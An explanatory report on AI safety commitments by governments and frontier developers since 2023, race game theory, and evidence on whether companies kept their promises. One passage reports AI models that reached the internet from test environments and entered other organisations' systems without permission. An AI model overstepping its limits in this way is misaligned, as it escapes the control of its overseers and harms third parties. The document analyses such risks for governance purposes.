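# Will governments and companies act on AI safety? The record so far and lessons from earlier dangerous technologies

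## What have governments and companies promised, and what would count as acting?

Since 2023, many governments and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have publicly promised to limit the harm those systems could do. Most of these promises concern frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American examples, and Zhipu AI is a Chinese one. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract without having been built specifically for any of those jobs. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a company that falls far enough behind is no longer a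 frontier developer.

The promises address a fairly stable set of dangers. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, distinguished deliberate misuse from loss of control. Someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Loss of control means that a model acts in ways its makers did not intend and may not be able to stop. The declaration also said that the "rapid and uncertain rate of change" made it especially urgent to understand the risks. Companies' policies address much the same dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared three developers' policies and found that each covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously. Loss of control has since become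 somewhat less theoretical. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that by September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar testing incidents.

A simple ban on dangerous models would be hard to write because AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful uses. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software is useful both to an engineer who wants to fix it and to a thief who wants to exploit it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 document in which companies promised both to test their models for dangerous cyber capabilities and to support AI research that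 helps combat cyber threats. Banning models with these capabilities would also prevent their use for defence. That is probably one reason most AI promises involve tests, safeguards and thresholds, and few involve outright bans.

### The promises since 2023

| Date | Promise | Who made it | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven US companies, later 16 companies | Test models before release, share information about risks, guard against theft, report publicly |
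| From September 2023 | Developers' own safety frameworks | Twelve companies by December 2025 | State which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do on finding them |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the European Union | Identify shared risks, build national policies, support research |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, set risk thresholds, hold back models that cannot stay below them |
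| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six US companies and President Trump | Set up internal controls, outside audits and oversight by the board |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies on the first day | Cooperate on evaluating models, share warnings of serious incidents |

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more signed in September, and Apple signed a year later. According to Wang and colleagues, the July version covered models more powerful than any then released, while the September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Neither version covered models already on the market. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

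At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to their own legal systems. They also looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They set no limit on any model and no deadline for passing a law. At the next summit, in Seoul, 27 nations went a little further. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed to develop common thresholds for judging when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks, such as help in making biological or chemical weapons. They did not set those thresholds at the summit.

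The companies' text from the same summit contains the strongest clause in any of these joint promises. Each developer commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risks below the thresholds it has set. Most of the other promises concern testing, disclosure and oversight, while this one concerns restraint, which means choosing not to build, test, deploy or speed up a technology that one could.

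But the surrounding paragraphs leave many of the decisions to the company. It sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and decides whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. It may also withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. A developer could therefore comply fully with the Seoul clause without ever halting a model, either by setting the threshold high or by judging its safeguards to be good enough. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government quoted Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

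A safety framework is a document that turns such a promise into rules the developer sets for itself. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, up to 3.4, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision can be a sign of care, since the science of testing models is young, but it also means that anyone checking whether a developer has kept to its framework has to specify the version.

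The two promises of late 2026 drew different groups. Mascellino reports that the White House Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that President Trump called it morally binding. The Paris Call followed six weeks later, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies that signed on the first day, and says others can still join. By the next day, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, with the UK and Japan among the additions, and nine companies, without the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries,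 had both joined the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to almost nothing.

### Four rungs of action

These documents differ in how much it would cost someone to break them, and four rungs of a ladder capture most of the difference.

The lowest is a statement, such as the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments or companies declare a concern or a general intention. A statement is hard to breach because it promises nothing definite. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or state that carries no legal penalty if broken, so breaking it risks little more than embarrassment. The 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the safety frameworks and the 2026 Accord are all voluntary commitments. The Paris Call contains both. Developers who signed it "commit" to disclose their models' known risks, but only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing safeguards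 from models and "recognize" the importance of sound internal governance.

Above these is a domestic law with penalties, such as the European Union's AI Act, which lets a public authority punish companies that don't comply. The highest rung is an international agreement with verification, which means a way to check that each party is keeping the agreement. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, for instance, international inspectors visit chemical plants. None of the six promises in the table reaches either of these two rungs.

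The ladder ranks consequences, but a detailed voluntary framework may still require more of a developer than a loosely drafted law. Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary promises also let companies try different methods and can apply across countries with different legal systems. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety at the time of the Seoul summit, thought they would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". But that regulation may not follow for years. In 2023 the companies described their White House promises as a stopgap until regulation arrived. In the 2026 Accord, by Mascellino's account, the signatories agreed only that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

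Verification matters on the lower rungs as well, since a promise that outsiders cannot check is hard to distinguish from no promise. In an extreme American case, an executive order of 2 June 2026 rests on a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier AI systems, and the administration has kept the framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked President Trump in September to publish it. Until the administration does, outsiders cannot know the framework's terms or judge whether a company has met them.

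Dual-use technology makes verification even harder. An inspector who finds a shell full of nerve gas knows what it is for, but a hall full of AI chips looks the same from the outside whether the model being trained there will design medicines or weapons. The same model may be able to do both. The governments behind the Paris Call seem not to have settled how much to say about verification. The Dutch and Élysée versions of *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results". The same sentence in the Canadian version omits it and lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

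### Signing, complying and changing behaviour

A company can sign a promise and then break it, or keep it by doing only what it would have done anyway. The Seoul commitments illustrate both. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Sixteen companies signed at first. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined days before the deadline, bringing the total to 20.

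By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes the other eight, which did not fully comply with this commitment. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

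Among the twelve that did publish, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the summit, so they had met the duty to publish by the day they signed. They may have written their frameworks partly because they expected such a demand, but that effect is hard to measure. At most nine of the 20 companies, then, published a framework because they had promised to. Even for those nine, publishing a framework is not the same as changing behaviour, which would mean, for example, holding a model back for another month of testing or spending money on security that would otherwise have gone into a larger training run.

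The same gap appeared almost immediately with the 2026 Accord. Deutscher (2026) observed in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the accord's recommended practices.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether companies keep their promises. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their White House promises, using what the companies had published about themselves, and the average was 53 per cent. A zero means that they found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have done the work without publishing it. They recommend that companies report what they did to fulfil a promise, perhaps six months after making it, so that readers can judge whether it changed anything. Without such reports, the public depends on leaks and journalists. Around the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety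 Institute, a government testing body, examine their models before release. The news outlet Politico, cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given that access.

A reasonable standard for "acting" is that a government or company has done what it promised, and that outsiders can check the evidence. For a developer, the strongest evidence would be a decision against its commercial interest, such as delaying a release, published with enough of the reasoning and test results to show that safety was the cause. Without that explanation, the cause is hard to judge, because developers delay models for many reasons and there is little public evidence about a product that is never released. Governments are easier to observe, because outsiders can see whether a legislature passes a law, a regulator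 fines a company, or a state that has accepted inspections lets the inspectors in.

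## Why can restraint fail even when everyone would gain from it?

A developer that delays a model to make it safer bears all the losses from the delay, including customers and perhaps its lead. Everyone shares the benefit, including rivals that did not wait. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. This is a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each has a reason not to. Economists and political scientists worked out most of the theory decades before anyone applied it to AI, and it specifies fairly exactly when restraint holds.

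### Free riders and weak links

Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without exercising any yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that if others produce a common good, I will receive it without contributing, and if they don't, my contribution alone won't produce it. Either way, I do better by keeping my money. The entry quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project will fail without him, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

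The economist Mancur Olson turned this observation into a general theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, each member receives only a small share of the benefit from its own contribution, and few people notice if it contributes nothing. Large groups therefore tend to provide too little of what their members all want, unless someone rewards those who contribute or punishes those who don't. Small groups do better, especially when one member gains so much that it would provide the good alone. Frontier AI looks fairly favourable by this measure because it has only a handful of leading companies and two leading states, though even a group of two can fail to cooperate.

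Whether restraint fails also depends on how individual efforts combine. Scott Barrett, another economist, distinguished several kinds of global public good in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Limiting climate change depends on total effort, since every country's emissions add to the same stock. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because one country that stops vaccinating can reinfect the others. Deflecting an asteroid takes only one country with a good enough rocket.

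AI safety seems to involve all three. One laboratory can invent a better way to test models and publish it for everyone. The danger from an industry-wide rush depends on how fast all the developers go. And if a single uncontrolled model could cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. In that last case, a careful company has a strong reason to hold back if all the others do, because its own lapse would put everyone at risk, but much less reason once one rival refuses.

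Those who hold back have few ways to punish a free rider. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a cooperating subgroup that retaliates by withdrawing its contributions also harms itself. Careful AI developers who resume racing to punish a careless one likewise increase the danger to themselves.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer joint restraint to a race. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image.

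| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 5 | 1 |

A gets 5 by racing instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races, so A races either way. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each still does better by breaking the promise.

Playing the game repeatedly can change the outcome. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in computer tournaments, which he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The winning program, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and afterwards copied its opponent's previous move.

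The condition for restraint is easiest to derive with a harsher rule, under which each side holds back until the other races and then races forever. Let *d* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1. A payoff two rounds away has weight *d*², and so on. A player who cheats gets 5 instead of 3 in the current round, a gain of 2. In every later round the cheat gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. Those future losses are worth 2(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which equals 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint holds if they are at least as large as the gain:

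2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, so *d* ≥ 1 − *d*, so *d* ≥ 0.5.

The threshold in terms of the payoffs is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1). Tit for tat is a milder punishment, so it requires more patient players. A player who cheats once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so restraint requires 3*d* ≥ 2, or *d* of at least two-thirds. The harsh rule deters cheating better, but a single false alarm ends cooperation for good.

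Suppose the cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds instead of one. The cheat now gains 2 in each of those rounds, for a total of 2(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*), and then loses 2*d*ᵏ/(1 − *d*) to the punishment that follows. Restraint requires the loss to be at least as large as the gain, which means *d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5. With *k* = 3, *d* must be at least 0.79, and with *k* = 12 it must be at least 0.94. At least half of the total weight a player gives to all rounds must therefore fall on those after detection.

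Quick detection can therefore make up for impatience. If a round lasts a month, an inspector who catches cheating within a month can deter even fairly short-sighted rivals. If detection takes a year, deterrence requires rivals who care a great deal about the distant future. But *d* also includes the chance that there will be later rounds. If a company expects the first developer past some threshold to win permanently, it sees little chance of being punished later, so even fast inspection does little to deter it.

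### The assurance game

Restraint can also fail when nobody wants to cheat. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) began with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate will catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase a rabbit instead. Game theorists also call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if and only if it trusts the other to hold back too.

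| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. A should hold back if 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, that is, if *p* is at least two-thirds. If A is only 60 per cent confident that B will hold back, it races, even though it would prefer that both held back and B may want the same.

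Changing any one of the four payoffs by a single point can lower that bar from two-thirds to one-half. This happens if joint restraint is worth 5 instead of 4, racing alone 2 instead of 3, joint racing 1 instead of 2, or restraining alone 1 instead of 0. Jervis listed all four changes in general terms, along with anything that makes each side expect the other to cooperate. He thought the fear of being exploited did the most to prevent cooperation between states. For example, a hunter who will starve without food tonight takes the rabbit, even if he trusts his companions.

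Suspicion can also reinforce itself. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined an armed householder meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. Jervis described a slower version between states, the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy threatened every country with a coast or colonies. A government that builds data centres only to avoid falling behind may look much the same to its rival as one that wants to dominate. Jervis added that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even well-founded trust in today's government may not last.

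### Which game are developers and states in?

The two games differ only in what a player would do if it were sure its rival had stopped. It would still race in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but in an assurance game it would stop too.

Some statements by company leaders suggest that companies face an assurance game. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

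These answers don't settle the matter, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers joint restraint to joint racing and would also support a pause that bound everyone. Repetition makes the two games even harder to tell apart. If *d* is high enough, a player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma does best by holding back with a partner who holds back and racing against one who always races, as in the assurance game. Agreeing to inspections is also weak evidence, since both kinds of player would gain from rules that bound everyone.

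Better evidence would show how a company or state behaves when it knows that a rival has slowed and believes that nobody would catch it speeding up. Internal planning documents or an outside assessor working inside the company might provide this evidence. If a developer responded to a rival's verified delay by releasing its own system sooner, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. It would also help to know how likely leaders privately think a disaster is and how they weigh that risk against winning.

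*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, shows how the type of game depends on those two estimates. The players decide whether to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If neither builds it, both get 0. Whoever wins gains *W* at the loser's expense, unless the winner loses control of its system, in which case both lose *D*. If the probability of losing control is *q*, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which falls below 0 once *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent.

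This makes an agreement possible at lower levels of risk than many people assume, but not easy. On the same payoffs, pausing is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival also pauses is at least (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). At the 10 per cent threshold, each side would have to be certain that the other would pause. If *q* is 20 per cent, a 44 per cent chance is enough. Raising leaders' estimates of the danger can therefore make an agreement possible and reduce the trust it requires. One reader of the post objected that leaders may value winning more than the post assumes, because superintelligence might spare them from ageing and vastly extend their own lives.

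Two rivals may not be in the same position. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how harmful losing control would be, the winner's advantage, the gap between the states and their uncertainty. It can be a stable pause, a stable race or an assurance game, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does. The leader may also pause while the laggard races, hoping to overtake. Racing dominates when the two states are nearly level.

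In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A laboratory game cannot show what a board of directors would do with billions of dollars at stake, but it suggests that a person who is cautious when ahead may become reckless after falling behind.

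### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

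A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But its AI is also slightly more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the added risk balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more.

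With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving *e*, the enmity between teams, cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 per cent for five. In the model, risk is therefore lower with fewer teams and friendlier relations, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and mergers as ways to achieve both.

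More surprisingly, they find that more information about capability can raise the risk. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. If neither team knows any team's capability, the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33 per cent, because a team that finds itself weak lowers its safety to improve its chance of winning. If each also knows the other's, the risk rises to 42 per cent, because a leader with a close rival lowers its safety to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, sharing all the information can be safer than each team knowing only about itself.

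This is consistent with the lesson about detection because the two involve different kinds of information. The teams in this model choose once, so none can reward or punish another's restraint, and learning a rival's capability can only tell a team how desperate its own position is. In a repeated game, knowing whether a rival is keeping an agreement makes it possible to punish violations. The two kinds of information can be hard to separate in practice, because an inspector who checks compliance may also reveal who is ahead.

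In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh then studied the problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and the danger grows as the leading firm moves beyond what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. In between, both are stable, and the firms may end up racing, the worse outcome, because each expects the other to race.

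In this model, the boundaries depend on the rate *α* at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, the rate *β* at which its rival's progress lowers it, and the speed *g* of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development. Pacing becomes possible once the hazard rate reaches (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and constant racing stops being stable above (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, because a paced firm then gives up less growth.

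Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide their progress until they deploy an AI model. The longer progress stays hidden, the larger the lead a cheat can build before its rival reacts, so at intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten it. The need for a short delay agrees with the condition *d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5, although the two theoretical models are quite different.

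But better monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which stopping is permanent. They find that when firms have moderate trust in each other, faster detection may lead them to wait for the rival to stop first. Stopping early and unconditionally is then no longer stable, though it becomes stable again once detection is fast enough. When trust is very low, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster.

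*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that if laboratories published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Armstrong's teams, by contrast, learn only who is winning, so they still have leads to protect. Gan grants that real publication falls short of complete openness, because laboratories delay it and keep some research private.

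In most of these models, competition increases the danger, but adding rivals does so in different ways. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. In Gan's model, each laboratory may do less research as rivals join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

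Gan also estimates the effect of a shared rule. In his main scenario, three laboratories race from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the comparison is more useful than either figure. If only one laboratory adopted the limit, the benefit would be much smaller, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit how fast each company moves.

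Researchers disagree most sharply over whether fear of a shared catastrophe can restrain anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the potential disaster is. Fudenberg and Koh, like Roussel and colleagues, find that a large enough danger makes restraint rational. The results probably differ largely because the models make different assumptions about whether one player's restraint reduces the risk. If a rival will cause the disaster anyway, a player cannot escape it by waiting, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the player's choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down lowers the risk, at least until its rival catches up. Whether a real leader could do the same depends on how far ahead it is and how quickly others could copy it.

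The models also assume different goals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that each economy cares about its capability relative to its opponent's, which makes any unilateral slowdown a loss and produces a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that states put survival first, and conclude that a superintelligence race is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. Governments have acted on both assumptions at different times, and the models cannot predict which one will guide a president or a chief executive.

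### Can talk of a race create one?

Critics of the word "race" say that it misdescribes these incentives and may help to cause a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to reach AGI before anyone else. That view assumes, among other things, that others are racing too or soon will be. A government that speeds up on this assumption gives its rivals evidence that it is racing. In the stag hunt, Jervis argued, a hunter who voices suspicion makes the others more likely to fear that he will leave, and so more likely to leave themselves. In the assurance game above, careless talk that lowers each side's confidence from 70 to 60 per cent is enough to turn joint restraint into a race, even though the payoffs are unchanged.

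Restraint can also fail because decision-makers overlook the option of both sides holding back. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built and if both did, and concluded that building was better on balance. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Arguments for racing to AGI often have the same gap. They compare a pause by one side with a race by both, but leave out a pause by both.

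Defenders of the race view reply that the competition is real. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which answered a call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion toward building it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", which would make any arms control agreement unstable. The post also quotes the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide because a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked. In the view of those who fear AI most, building a superintelligence is equivalent to firing it, so a state that had held back could not retaliate in time.

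The reply is right that changing the label would not remove the commercial pressure on a company or the fear of a secret project. But Aschenbrenner's and Ash's arguments are mostly about how badly a trusting side would suffer and how easily the other could cheat. Those are reasons to demand more assurance before holding back, and they fit a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma. The label still matters because it affects what people try next. They have reason to pay for inspectors, or to find out what would reassure a rival, only if they think the rival might stop once reassured.

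## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

A developer can judge a rival's promise to hold back by whether the rival kept its earlier promises. The most detailed evidence concerns the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. Researchers have also graded the safety frameworks companies promised in Seoul, and companies have since rewritten many of the rules in them.

### The White House commitments

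Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to study risks to society, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two researchers separately assessed each of the 16 companies on what it had itself published by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. They scored an indicator 1 if they found adequate evidence and 0 if they didn't. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the full team settled the rest by discussion.

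OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83 per cent), against an average of 53 per cent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, but it signed only in July 2024 and had five months to show results, while the others had at least 15. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, against about 40 per cent for the rest. This gap doesn't show that membership makes companies keep their commitments, because the six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are large developers whose ordinary business already includes much of what the commitments describe, while some of the other signatories build few models of their own.

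Scores varied even more between commitments than between these two groups.

| White House commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
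| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |

The top score is inflated because companies that made no sound or image models automatically received full marks. Among the seven that made such models, the average was 84 per cent. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. The 17 per cent average for protecting them comes from the paper's main text, where 11 companies score zero. The paper's detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23 per cent and leave ten companies at zero.

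Some of these companies may protect their weights well without saying so. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, and they have security reasons to keep details private. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

Yes-or-no scoring can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Google, Microsoft and Meta a point for including AI systems in their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, reported that all three companies' bounties excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. All 16 companies also earned a point for joining a forum on AI safety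 because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government agency.

The scores are best read as a measure of how much of the promised behaviour companies could show in public. They cannot show whether the promises changed that behaviour. For example, every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies also report this to advertise their models. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would have to compare what companies did before and after July 2023, or compare them with similar companies that never signed, and Wang and colleagues did neither.

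### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required companies to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 summit. Twelve signatories eventually published one. Magic and Naver did so in 2024, Amazon did so the day before the summit, and xAI released a draft on the day the summit opened. Later that month, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully met the commitments. It included Meta, even though Meta had published a framework, because the commitments also covered what a framework should contain.

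Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). That was about 16 months after the deadline.

Not every framework covers the Seoul promise to halt a model that is too dangerous. METR found in December 2025 that nine of the 12 frameworks gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Fewer than a third of the 20 signatories therefore had their own written rules for stopping at both stages.

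Most of the frameworks are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. The median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest at 8.

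The standard is deliberately demanding, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied its peers' best written provision on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so much of the shortfall is in areas where at least one company has already written something better. No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, outsiders can't tell whether a company has exceeded its own limit. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

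Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written, while the Future of Life Institute's index also covers what they do. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas. They used 37 indicators based on public documents, research, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

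Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add the safeguards they need. The grades also measure companies' safety practices in general, not whether they kept their promises. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but DeepSeek never did, so DeepSeek's F is not evidence that it broke them.

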